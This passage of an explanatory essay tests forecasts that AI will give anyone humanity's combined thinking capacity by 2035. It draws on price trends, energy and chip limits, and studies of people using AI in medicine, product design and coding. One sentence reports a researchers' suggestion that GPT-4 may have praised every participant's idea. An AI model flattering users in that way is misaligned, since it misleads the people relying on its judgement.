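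A developer can easily give copies of an AI different incentives, for example by rewarding one copy for finding another's mistakes. But because both copies have the same training, the critic may overlook the mistakes that the first copy missed. Genewein and colleagues also describe AI economies in which agents compete through prices and auctions. This competition could direct effort to neglected problems, even if the agents think alike.

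Sharing experience works against all of this. If the thousand hospital copies merged what they had learned every night, each would soon know what the others knew, but they would also start making the same mistakes. A developer could keep some copies apart until they had reached their own conclusions, much as scientists ask a separate laboratory to repeat an experiment. This would sacrifice some of the speed that makes copies attractive, and nobody has yet measured how much more independent the copies' conclusions would be.

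## What one person could afford by 2035

Someone has to pay to run a billion copies of an AI, so Altman's prediction that in 2035 "anyone" could have the intellectual capacity of everyone is partly a forecast about prices. The idea of putting a price on humanity's combined thinking predates chatbots.

### Kurzweil's $1,000

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, predicted when $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains can do together. He assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

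10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

For the whole human race he multiplied by 10 billion people, which gives 2 × 10²⁶. His dates were:

| Computing power | Price falls to $1,000 | Price falls to one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | About 2023 | About 2037 |
| All human brains | About 2049 | About 2059 |

The dates come from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the calculating machines of the twentieth century:

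calculations a second for $1,000 = 10^E, where E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

The exponent E grows exponentially, so the improvement keeps speeding up. The formula gives E = 26.2 for 2049 and 26.6 for 2050. Matching the human race requires an E of 26.3, so his arithmetic is right. The cost of computing has to fall by a factor of ten billion in the 26 years between the first date and the third, which is an average factor of 2.4 a year.

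Chips have improved more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A bit-operation is a smaller unit than Kurzweil's calculation, since one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations. Even if each bit-operation counted as a full calculation, $1,000 would have bought only 1/36 of a brain in early 2023 and 1/14 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, and on the same assumption, $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil attributes to one brain in late 2032 and to all human brains in about 2090.

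Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate. By the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, $1,000 already bought as much computing power as several brains in 2023. Kurzweil argued that errors of this size would move his dates by only a few years. That is true on his curve, where a 20-fold increase takes about three and a half years, but at 1.49-fold growth a year it takes seven and a half.

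AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises a related forecast from Kurzweil's 2005 book, that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. If capacity equal to all human intelligence costs $1,000, a billion times as much costs $1 trillion. Companies are already close to spending that much a year on AI chips and data centres, about two decades before the forecast date, but computing prices have fallen more slowly than he predicted.

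Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, because a machine with a brain's computing power still needs the right software. Altman forecasts the price of a given level of performance, which falls when either hardware or software improves. This is the main reason his date can be 14 years earlier than Kurzweil's.

### Altman's three observations

Altman's *Three Observations* is about the economics of AI. One observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, though Altman doesn't say how much.

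Altman also says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example is the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that drop took 14 to 18 months, the price fell 28- to 73-fold a year, much faster than tenfold. Altman compares his rule with Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, computing would become about 100 times cheaper under Moore's law, while a given level of AI would become ten billion times cheaper under Altman's rule.

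Altman's remaining observation is that the value of intelligence to society rises faster than exponentially as intelligence increases in equal steps. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so investors would lose interest if the value of each step only doubled, but would have reason to continue if it eventually grew more than tenfold. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He gives no measurements to support this observation, and it is the hardest of the three to test because there is no agreed unit for intelligence or its value.

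Altman doesn't derive his 2035 sentence from these observations, but it is easy to reconstruct from them. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year for ten years, the same money buys 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as much. There are 8.2 billion people, so if someone's AI budget in February 2025 bought the equivalent of one person, the same budget in early 2035 would buy the equivalent of everyone. The two numbers are so close that Altman may well have had this calculation in mind, though this is a guess.

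The reconstruction depends on two numbers, the yearly fall in price, r, and the number of human-equivalents that the budget bought in 2025, h:

years needed = log(8.2 × 10⁹ ÷ h) ÷ log r

With h = 1 and ten years to go, r has to be at least 9.8. Altman's rule gives r = 10, only slightly above that minimum.

Setting h to 1 is generous for an ordinary user. Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users, could run about 7 million human-equivalents in October 2025. Split equally, that would have been roughly a hundredth of a human-equivalent per user, and only for tasks GPT-5 could do. Starting from a hundredth delays the date by two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or by more than three if they fall fourfold. The delay is the same for someone who can spend only a hundredth as much as the person in the calculation, and a claim about "anyone" has to include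 such people.

### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises measurements by Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different times over three years. In January 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

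The price of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on the games. At the average rate, the reconstruction reaches 8.2 billion human-equivalents in early 2034, a year before Altman's date of 2035.

However, the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, from 75-fold a year when it is new to only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The slowdown matters a lot here because the reconstruction follows one level of performance, that of 2025, for a whole decade. If the rate slides smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years and 240,000-fold in the next eight. In 2035 the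 budget then buys about 84 million human-equivalents, or 1% of humanity, and it doesn't buy all 8.2 billion until early 2038. If the rate keeps slowing after the second year, the date is later still. Roodman and Bye also mention coarser evidence that prices have fallen at about the 13-fold rate since late 2021, so the slowdown may not be the same for every level.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower average price decline, roughly five- to tenfold a year. They used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Then they estimated how the price of a given score changed, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

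| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Fixing software is the closest of the three tasks to paid work, but its estimate rests on only 13 data points, and the interval includes a price increase.

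These figures are well below an earlier Epoch AI result, in which prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier analysis tracking the price per token, since newer models use more tokens on each question as their reasoning gets longer. They add that it began earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered far fewer models. Epoch AI's newer 13-fold figure also measures the cost of reaching a score, but it is still higher than theirs, probably because it tracks the cheapest option at each level and includes the very cheap models of 2026. The two results are compatible for mathematics, but for science 13-fold is just outside the interval.

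Part of any fall in price comes from competition, which can't cut prices forever because profit margins can shrink only so far. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so nobody can charge much more than the running costs. They found that the price for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms.

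*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability based on 64 benchmarks, and used a regression to find how the price per token changed from month to month for models of equal ability. The price fell by about 40% a year, less than a factor of two, from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall at all in the last six months of that period. If it continued to fall by 40% a year, the reconstruction would take until about 2070.

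Zhu's index averages across the models on sale, while the other studies track the best bargains. The best bargain is the better guide to what somebody could afford, because a buyer is free to choose it. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one, but says the data can't test Epoch AI's result. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data.

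One of Zhu's findings counts against the faster estimates. Zhu found signs that newer models had seen the questions from six of the benchmarks that anchor the ability scale during training. Leaving those benchmarks out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two methods of handling measurement error it cut the estimated fall in price by more than half. If cheap models score well partly because they trained on the questions, the price of real work has fallen less than estimates based on those scores would indicate.

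Readers commenting on Epoch AI's summary raised two further objections. Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may reflect subsidies rather than progress. Another reader argued that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and that the total price probably falls more slowly. Subsidies should matter less for open-weight models, since many competing firms sell access to them. The need for checking is harder to dismiss, because if it takes a person one minute per task, that person can't approve the work of eight billion agents however far token prices fall.

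The table gives the date for each rate, starting in February 2025 with one human-equivalent.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Budget buys 8.2 billion human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | Early 2034 |
| 10-fold | Altman | Early 2035 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 2039 |
| 4-fold | Genewein and colleagues, cautious case | 2041 |
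| 1.7-fold | Zhu, all models on sale | About 2070 |

Three of the most relevant estimates are similar. In Epoch AI's data, the price of a level of AI performance first reached two years earlier falls 4.7-fold a year. The price of open-weight models falls about as fast, and Genewein and colleagues use a rate of at least fourfold. The estimates aren't fully independent, because Genewein and colleagues rely partly on Gundlach's work. Still, a date around 2040 seems better supported than 2035, even before allowing for a smaller starting budget.

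### Why the best models get more expensive

People may not be able to afford more of the best AI even as the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next 1% of performance takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. This fits Altman's logarithm, in which each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed.

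The philosopher Toby Ord expects such costs to last, because he thinks further progress will come mainly from giving models more time to think, and users pay for that time on every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the costs can be significant at first but don't persist, because the price of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Both could be right, since each record result may be expensive at first and cheap two years later.

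Altman's standard is the people of 2025, so a person in 2035 would not need the best AI of 2035. They would still need AI good enough to replace those people, which the models of 2025 were not. Even billions of copies of GPT-5 would fail at any task that GPT-5 always fails. The price of an adequate system cannot start falling until one exists.

Suppose one appears in early 2028 and a single human-equivalent then costs a person's entire AI budget. For that budget to buy 8.2 billion human-equivalents by early 2035, the price would have to fall 26-fold a year. Prices for new levels do fall faster than that at first, but on the slowing curve described above, the budget would buy only about 800,000. Employing as many skilled workers as a large city has would be extraordinary, but 800,000 is about a ten-thousandth of what Altman described.

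### DeepMind's ten billion

The number 10¹⁰ also appears in the DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues multiply effective compute tenfold a year for a decade. It seems to confirm the reconstruction, but it measures something else. Their tenfold growth is for the whole world's AI, and it includes a 2.5-fold yearly increase in spending on hardware. Over ten years, that factor alone accounts for almost 10,000 of the ten billion. A person whose budget stays the same gets only the other two factors, cheaper hardware and better algorithms:

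1.5 × 3 = 4.5 per year, and 4.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 million

Genewein and colleagues do this calculation themselves for readers who doubt that investment can keep growing, and round the yearly fall in cost down to a factor of four. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. They imagine almost anyone being able to pay for runs like those that produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations or moved the Bun project to a new language. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", by which they mean that thinking at today's level becomes a cheap, standard product sold by many suppliers.

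In this cautious case, $1,000 buys about a million times as much in 2035 as it did in 2025. If $1,000 bought one human-equivalent in 2025, 8.2 billion of them would cost nearly $8 million in 2035. A rich person or a medium-sized company could afford that, but most people could not.

Genewein and colleagues also give reasons why costs might fall more slowly. More advanced systems may need much more computing power, and much of the useful work may require those systems. In computer security, for example, a defender who uses last year's cheap model may lose to an attacker who pays for this year's. Developers may also use a large share of new computing power for research and simulations instead of serving customers.

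### Power for one user and for everyone

A low price is no use to a buyer if the machines can't run. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the brains of everyone in 2025 used:

20 watts × 8.2 × 10⁹ = 1.64 × 10¹¹ watts, or 164 gigawatts

If AI needed as much power as a brain for each human-equivalent, one person using the capacity Altman described would need 164 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres are close to one gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, according to Epoch AI.

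Twenty watts is a fair guess for the power present technology needs to produce text at the speed of human thought. GPT-5 needed about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second to do this, which takes between 2 and 70 watts on an H100 chip that draws 700 watts and runs at 5% to 30% of its rated speed. Work that would take a person an hour may take more energy than this suggests, because the model often uses several times as many tokens as a person would think in that hour.

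Serving one user would be possible, at enormous expense, but there would not be enough power to serve everyone. If all 8.2 billion people used this much computing at the same moment, the machines would need 1.3 × 10²¹ watts, about 7,700 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if each person used it for only one hour a year, with those hours spread evenly, the machines would need almost nine tenths of that sunlight. All the electricity the world now generates, about 3.6 terawatts on average, would support 22 users at a time.

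The fact that any one person can have this therefore doesn't mean that everyone can have it at once, just as a bank can pay out any one customer's savings but not every customer's on the same morning. How many people could have it at once depends on how much less energy AI will need.

| Energy saving compared with a brain | One user | All 8.2 billion users at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 164 gigawatts | 7,700 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
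| A thousandfold | 164 megawatts | 7.7 times that sunlight |
| A millionfold | 164 kilowatts | 370 times the world's electricity |
| Ten-billionfold | 16 watts | 4% of the world's electricity |

If energy use fell as fast as Altman expects prices to fall, the last row would describe 2035, and as much thinking as all of humanity does would take less power than a light bulb. At the cautious fourfold rate, the row above it would describe 2035, and one user would need as much electricity as about 160 American homes. A company could afford that, but supplying that much to everyone would still be far from feasible. Energy use will probably fall more slowly than prices, because prices can also fall when profit margins shrink, which doesn't save any electricity.

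Physics limits how much of the saving can come from better chips. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second and each operation erases one bit, the minimum power is about three millionths of a watt, roughly one seven-millionth of what a brain uses. Today's chips use hundreds of millions of times the minimum energy per operation. Even at the minimum, if 8.2 billion users each ran the equivalent of 8.2 billion brains, together they would need more than 50 times the world's electricity.

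Better software isn't subject to this limit, because it can reduce the number of operations. Engineers could also, in principle, build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. So no law of physics rules out giving everyone as much thought as all of humanity produces. But to reach that by 2035, software would have to improve far faster than the threefold a year that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

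### Chips and unreleased models

The supply of chips sets a tighter limit over the next few years. By Epoch AI's estimate, a single user who wanted 8.2 billion agents on the most capable models would be asking for about 50 to 250 times as many agents as the chips shipped through 2027 could run. On cheap models, Stewart's upper bound is nearly 2 billion agents, so that user would need four times the world's supply of chips.

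If the world's capacity for running agents grows between 2.6-fold a year (the recent growth in raw computing power) and 4.6-fold a year (the recent growth in agent capacity), the world could serve between 8 and 4,200 such users at a time by the end of 2035, provided its chips did nothing else. Even if Altman's 2028 forecast comes true and effective compute then grows tenfold a year, only about one person in 800 could be served this way at a time.

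Even with today's much smaller requests, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so for a while they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. But that can increase their computing power at most three- to fivefold. After that, Epoch AI points out, they can keep up the pace only if the whole world builds computing power faster, which would require dramatic economic changes.

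The shortage also limits what we can infer from the price trends. A list price is what a customer pays for a few million more tokens when the seller has chips to spare. If one customer asked for a hundred times the world's supply, the seller would have to refuse or raise the price, however far the list price had fallen.

Some models aren't for sale at any price, so the few people with access to them can do things that nobody else can buy. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. According to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief*, partners in its Project Glasswing were using the model to find and fix flaws before the public could use it. djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the Claude models Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 were also internal.

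So far, holding back an ability has mostly just delayed public access to it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by a few months to a year, so an ability that one company holds back is likely to reach the market through another. Releasing a model a year later delays the date when anyone can afford what it does by about a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty about prices. It would matter more if companies or governments permanently kept some abilities from the public. Altman expects AI companies to open-source more of their models, but he also expects "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". If those limitations covered the research skills that make the best human groups so capable, his forecast would fail for most people even if the price fell on schedule.

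## What people achieve when they have AI

Altman predicted that within a decade, cheap AI would perhaps make everyone capable of accomplishing more than the most impactful person of 2025. What people accomplish with AI depends on them as well as on the system.

Take a shop owner whose sales are falling and who has a very capable AI system. The owner still has to:

1. choose a goal, such as winning customers back or closing before the savings run out
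2. state the goal clearly enough for the system to work on the right problem
3. supply context, such as the roadworks that began outside in March
4. judge whether the advice is sound
5. act on it, which may take money or the landlord's consent

If each of the five steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if the system never makes a mistake. A good system can help with the steps, for example by asking the owner what has changed in the street, so the owner's real chances may be higher than 33%.

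### Patients who asked a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured some of these losses in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in a scenario, name the possible conditions and decide what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

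| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the model's answer, when it received the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| In the conversation between model and participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The second row, where people had to supply the context, shows more than a quarter fewer correct answers than the first. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also sometimes misinterpreted the information they were given. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

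Participants left out about half of the remaining correct answers when they had to judge what they had read. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on what to do next, and both were less accurate than the models alone.

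The participants were acting out a written case, so they did not feel the pain they described, and the models date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with members of the public and 2026 models. In July 2025, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed a larger trial that compared AI with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

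Newer studies mostly replace the patient with a simulation. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patients about 60 difficult cases. The physicians got 48% right and the models averaged 27%, partly because models tended to stop asking questions too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found that later models did better than earlier ones when they had to gather the facts themselves, but none exceeded 68%. The paper infers that scaling alone probably won't solve the problem. That seems premature, since the best score so far is weak evidence of how the next model will do. Simulated patients are also an imperfect substitute. When Bean and colleagues tried them, the models scored better than they had with real users.

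Doctors spend much of their training learning to turn a patient's own account into a clear case, a step that these models do badly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between that account and the tidy case in an exam the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

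Even with good context, someone has to decide which mistakes matter more. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice to the public, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent cases but had an unnecessary-care rate of 57%. Gemini Pro's unnecessary-care rate was 15%, but it missed 64% of the cases that needed a professional. A parent afraid of missing an emergency might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, while an uninsured worker who would have to pay for unnecessary care might prefer Gemini Pro.

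People with some training can get much more out of AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the Oxford-led study, which used different cases. But the students probably knew better than that study's participants which findings to mention and which suggestions to reject.

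### One employee with AI and two without

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble offered a more favourable setting, because its staff were experts working on familiar problems. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a one-day workshop there between May and July 2024, in which professionals developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. The researchers randomly assigned 791 of them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals.

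| Who did the work | Quality, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 64th percentile. One employee with AI did at least as well as two without it, which is useful to a company but far below the combined capacity of everyone in 2025.

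AI also partly made up for missing expertise. Among staff who seldom developed products, working in pairs without AI added almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations), while working alone with AI added 0.32. Researchers usually proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed marketable ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI.

Judging ideas was again the weak step. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI only about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model may have praised every idea, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't fully developed them themselves. AI users still submitted better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with, but they were less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top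 tenth. This mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys such as Microsoft's, in which 58% of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier (Xinhua, *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users*, 2026).

AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, and judges may have partly rewarded the extra detail. Many participants kept more than three quarters of GPT-4's text, and the experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it is hard to tell how much the participants themselves contributed.

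### Code written and software released

Turning an idea into a product takes several steps, and software developers leave a public record of most of them on GitHub, a website where they store and share code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

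| What they counted | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In the standard formula for such a process, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight:

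output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output doubles while human effort stays the same, total output rises by 21%. If AI output becomes infinite, total output rises by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights for illustration, but there is a limit with any weights. As long as people have to do a stage that AI can't replace, more AI at the other stages can raise total output only so far.

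After software is published, somebody still has to use it. In a study of four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. A third possible explanation, that people have limited time for apps, matters more for Altman's forecast, because that limit means everyone's apps can't all reach as many users as the most successful app of 2025, however good they become.

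Counting releases gives a corrected typo the same weight as a complete rewrite, so the 30% could understate the gain. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where AI saves the most work. And developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not have removed every difference between adopters and non-adopters. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

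### Eleven days on Bun

The rewrite of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, shows how much one person can do when every step goes well. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, which Sumner estimates would have taken a small team a full year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* suggests that such estimates are usually too low, because the old program keeps changing while the team rewrites it.

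Sumner had an unusual advantage at each step. The goal was clear, since the new program had to do exactly what the old one did. To specify it, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, then wrote this up as a guide. The old code supplied most of the context, and Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, knew the rest. Sumner could judge the result with an existing set of tests, which had about a million checks, and at least two Claude agents looked for faults in each piece of code that another agent had written. Sumner also had the authority to put the new version into use.

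The work still took a lot of supervision. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo each other's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed and then divided 64 agents among four separate copies of the project. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and corrected the process that caused them.

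By Demirer's measures, the project would count as thousands of commits and perhaps one release, which shows why counting releases can mislead. The new version went into Anthropic's coding tool in June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change, which is a good result for a rewrite.

### How typical such users are

Few people could repeat this. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had a model that the public could not yet use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens, which would have cost an estimated $165,000, about 12 times the world's yearly economic output per person. If prices fall to a quarter of their level each year, the cautious rate from the discussion of prices, the same run would cost about $40 after six years. Repeating it would then depend less on money than on knowing what to ask for and having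 a million checks ready.

Skill also affects who benefits from ordinary use. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but only experienced programmers became more productive. In the Procter & Gamble study, by contrast, people new to product development gained about as much from AI as specialists did. The tasks may explain the difference, because a proposal only has to impress a judge, whereas code has to work, and a novice may not be able to tell why it doesn't.

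Most people of working age don't use AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period by adjusting data on its own products for market share, internet access and population. The table combines figures from Microsoft (2026), Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) and two news reports on the latest edition: one from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

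| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

The gap between the mostly richer North and the mostly poorer South grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, although the ratio of their shares hardly changed. Individual countries differ much more. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, 33.0% in the United States and 13.4% in Thailand.

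In these figures, someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who works with AI all day. At about 4,000 tokens each, the 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day in late 2025 average roughly 23,000 tokens a day for each of 700 million users. By Willison's figures, Sumner's agents wrote about 63 million tokens a day, nearly 3,000 times that average.

### Agents that need less direction

Much of this evidence comes from people who typed questions into a chat window. An agent can read the files, request missing information, test its answer and act on it, so in principle it can take over most of the steps after someone chooses a goal. The Fermat project came close to this, since the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line goal.

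Some experiments suggest that people would get better results by letting AI work alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis. In both studies, the AI did better alone than with a doctor. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such comparisons, concludes that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people should focus on specifying and checking the work.

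But in comparisons like these, someone has usually prepared the case before giving it to the AI. If the AI has to work from an ordinary person's account, it loses part of its lead, and extra information restores only some of what it lost. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models' advice on caring for wounds after surgery. The models made errors in 68% of their answers when given only the immediate situation, 63% when also given details of the operation, and 55% when given the patient's aftercare leaflet as well.

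The coding data are a more direct test, and the results so far are discouraging. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by about 20%. Together these gains come to 32% (1.1 × 1.2), which accounts for the whole rise in releases. Agents that work alone increased the number of commits but apparently added very little to releases. Those agents were new when the study ended, and companies may need time to reorganise how they review code.

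*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users mostly led the collaboration and often ran into friction. They tried to recover from errors in different ways, with different results. Users' leading role could change quickly as models improve, but the change would be hard for outsiders to see. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) had to generate new answers to old questions because its researchers knew of no comparable public collection of real conversations with the latest models.

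Agents will probably close the gap first in work like Bun's, where a program can check the result and one person has the authority to use it. The shop owner's agent could read the accounts and draft a letter to the landlord, but it couldn't decide whether the owner would rather keep the shop or retire.

### Which user to measure

Whether a test should include a user depends on the forecast. Altman's claim about data centres in 2028 concerns what the machines could do, so a test without a user is appropriate. The system should still get what a user would have. In a medical test, that includes the patient's own words and a chance to ask questions, because a test that uses a doctor's write-up of the case also measures the doctor's work.

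The results an expert gets with a large budget show the most that anyone can currently get from a system. They are the right test for a claim that one person somewhere could match a research field. Sumner's 11 days are evidence of this kind.

Altman wrote "anyone" in his sentence about 2035, so a test of it would need ordinary adults from the whole world, including the four in five people of working age who don't yet use AI. The examiners would have to fix the participants' budget and training in advance, because an hour of instruction, which the AI users at Procter & Gamble received, could change the result. Judging by the median adult would interpret "anyone" leniently, since half of all adults would do no better.

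It would be best to run all of these on the same tasks, along with a group that has no AI. In the Oxford-led study, participants' success rate was at most 36% of the models' own (34.5 ÷ 94.9), and they did worse than the control group. Testing the models alone would have shown neither result. If agents need less direction over time, that percentage should rise from year to year. The examiners would also have to wait for results, for example by checking the shop owner's sales after six months to see whether AI had helped.

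## Writing a forecast that can be checked

A test of what people can do with AI settles a forecast only if someone set the rules before the results were known. Forecasters who compare AI with all of humanity have seldom done that, so their claims are hard to score even after the forecast date has passed.

### Musk's dates

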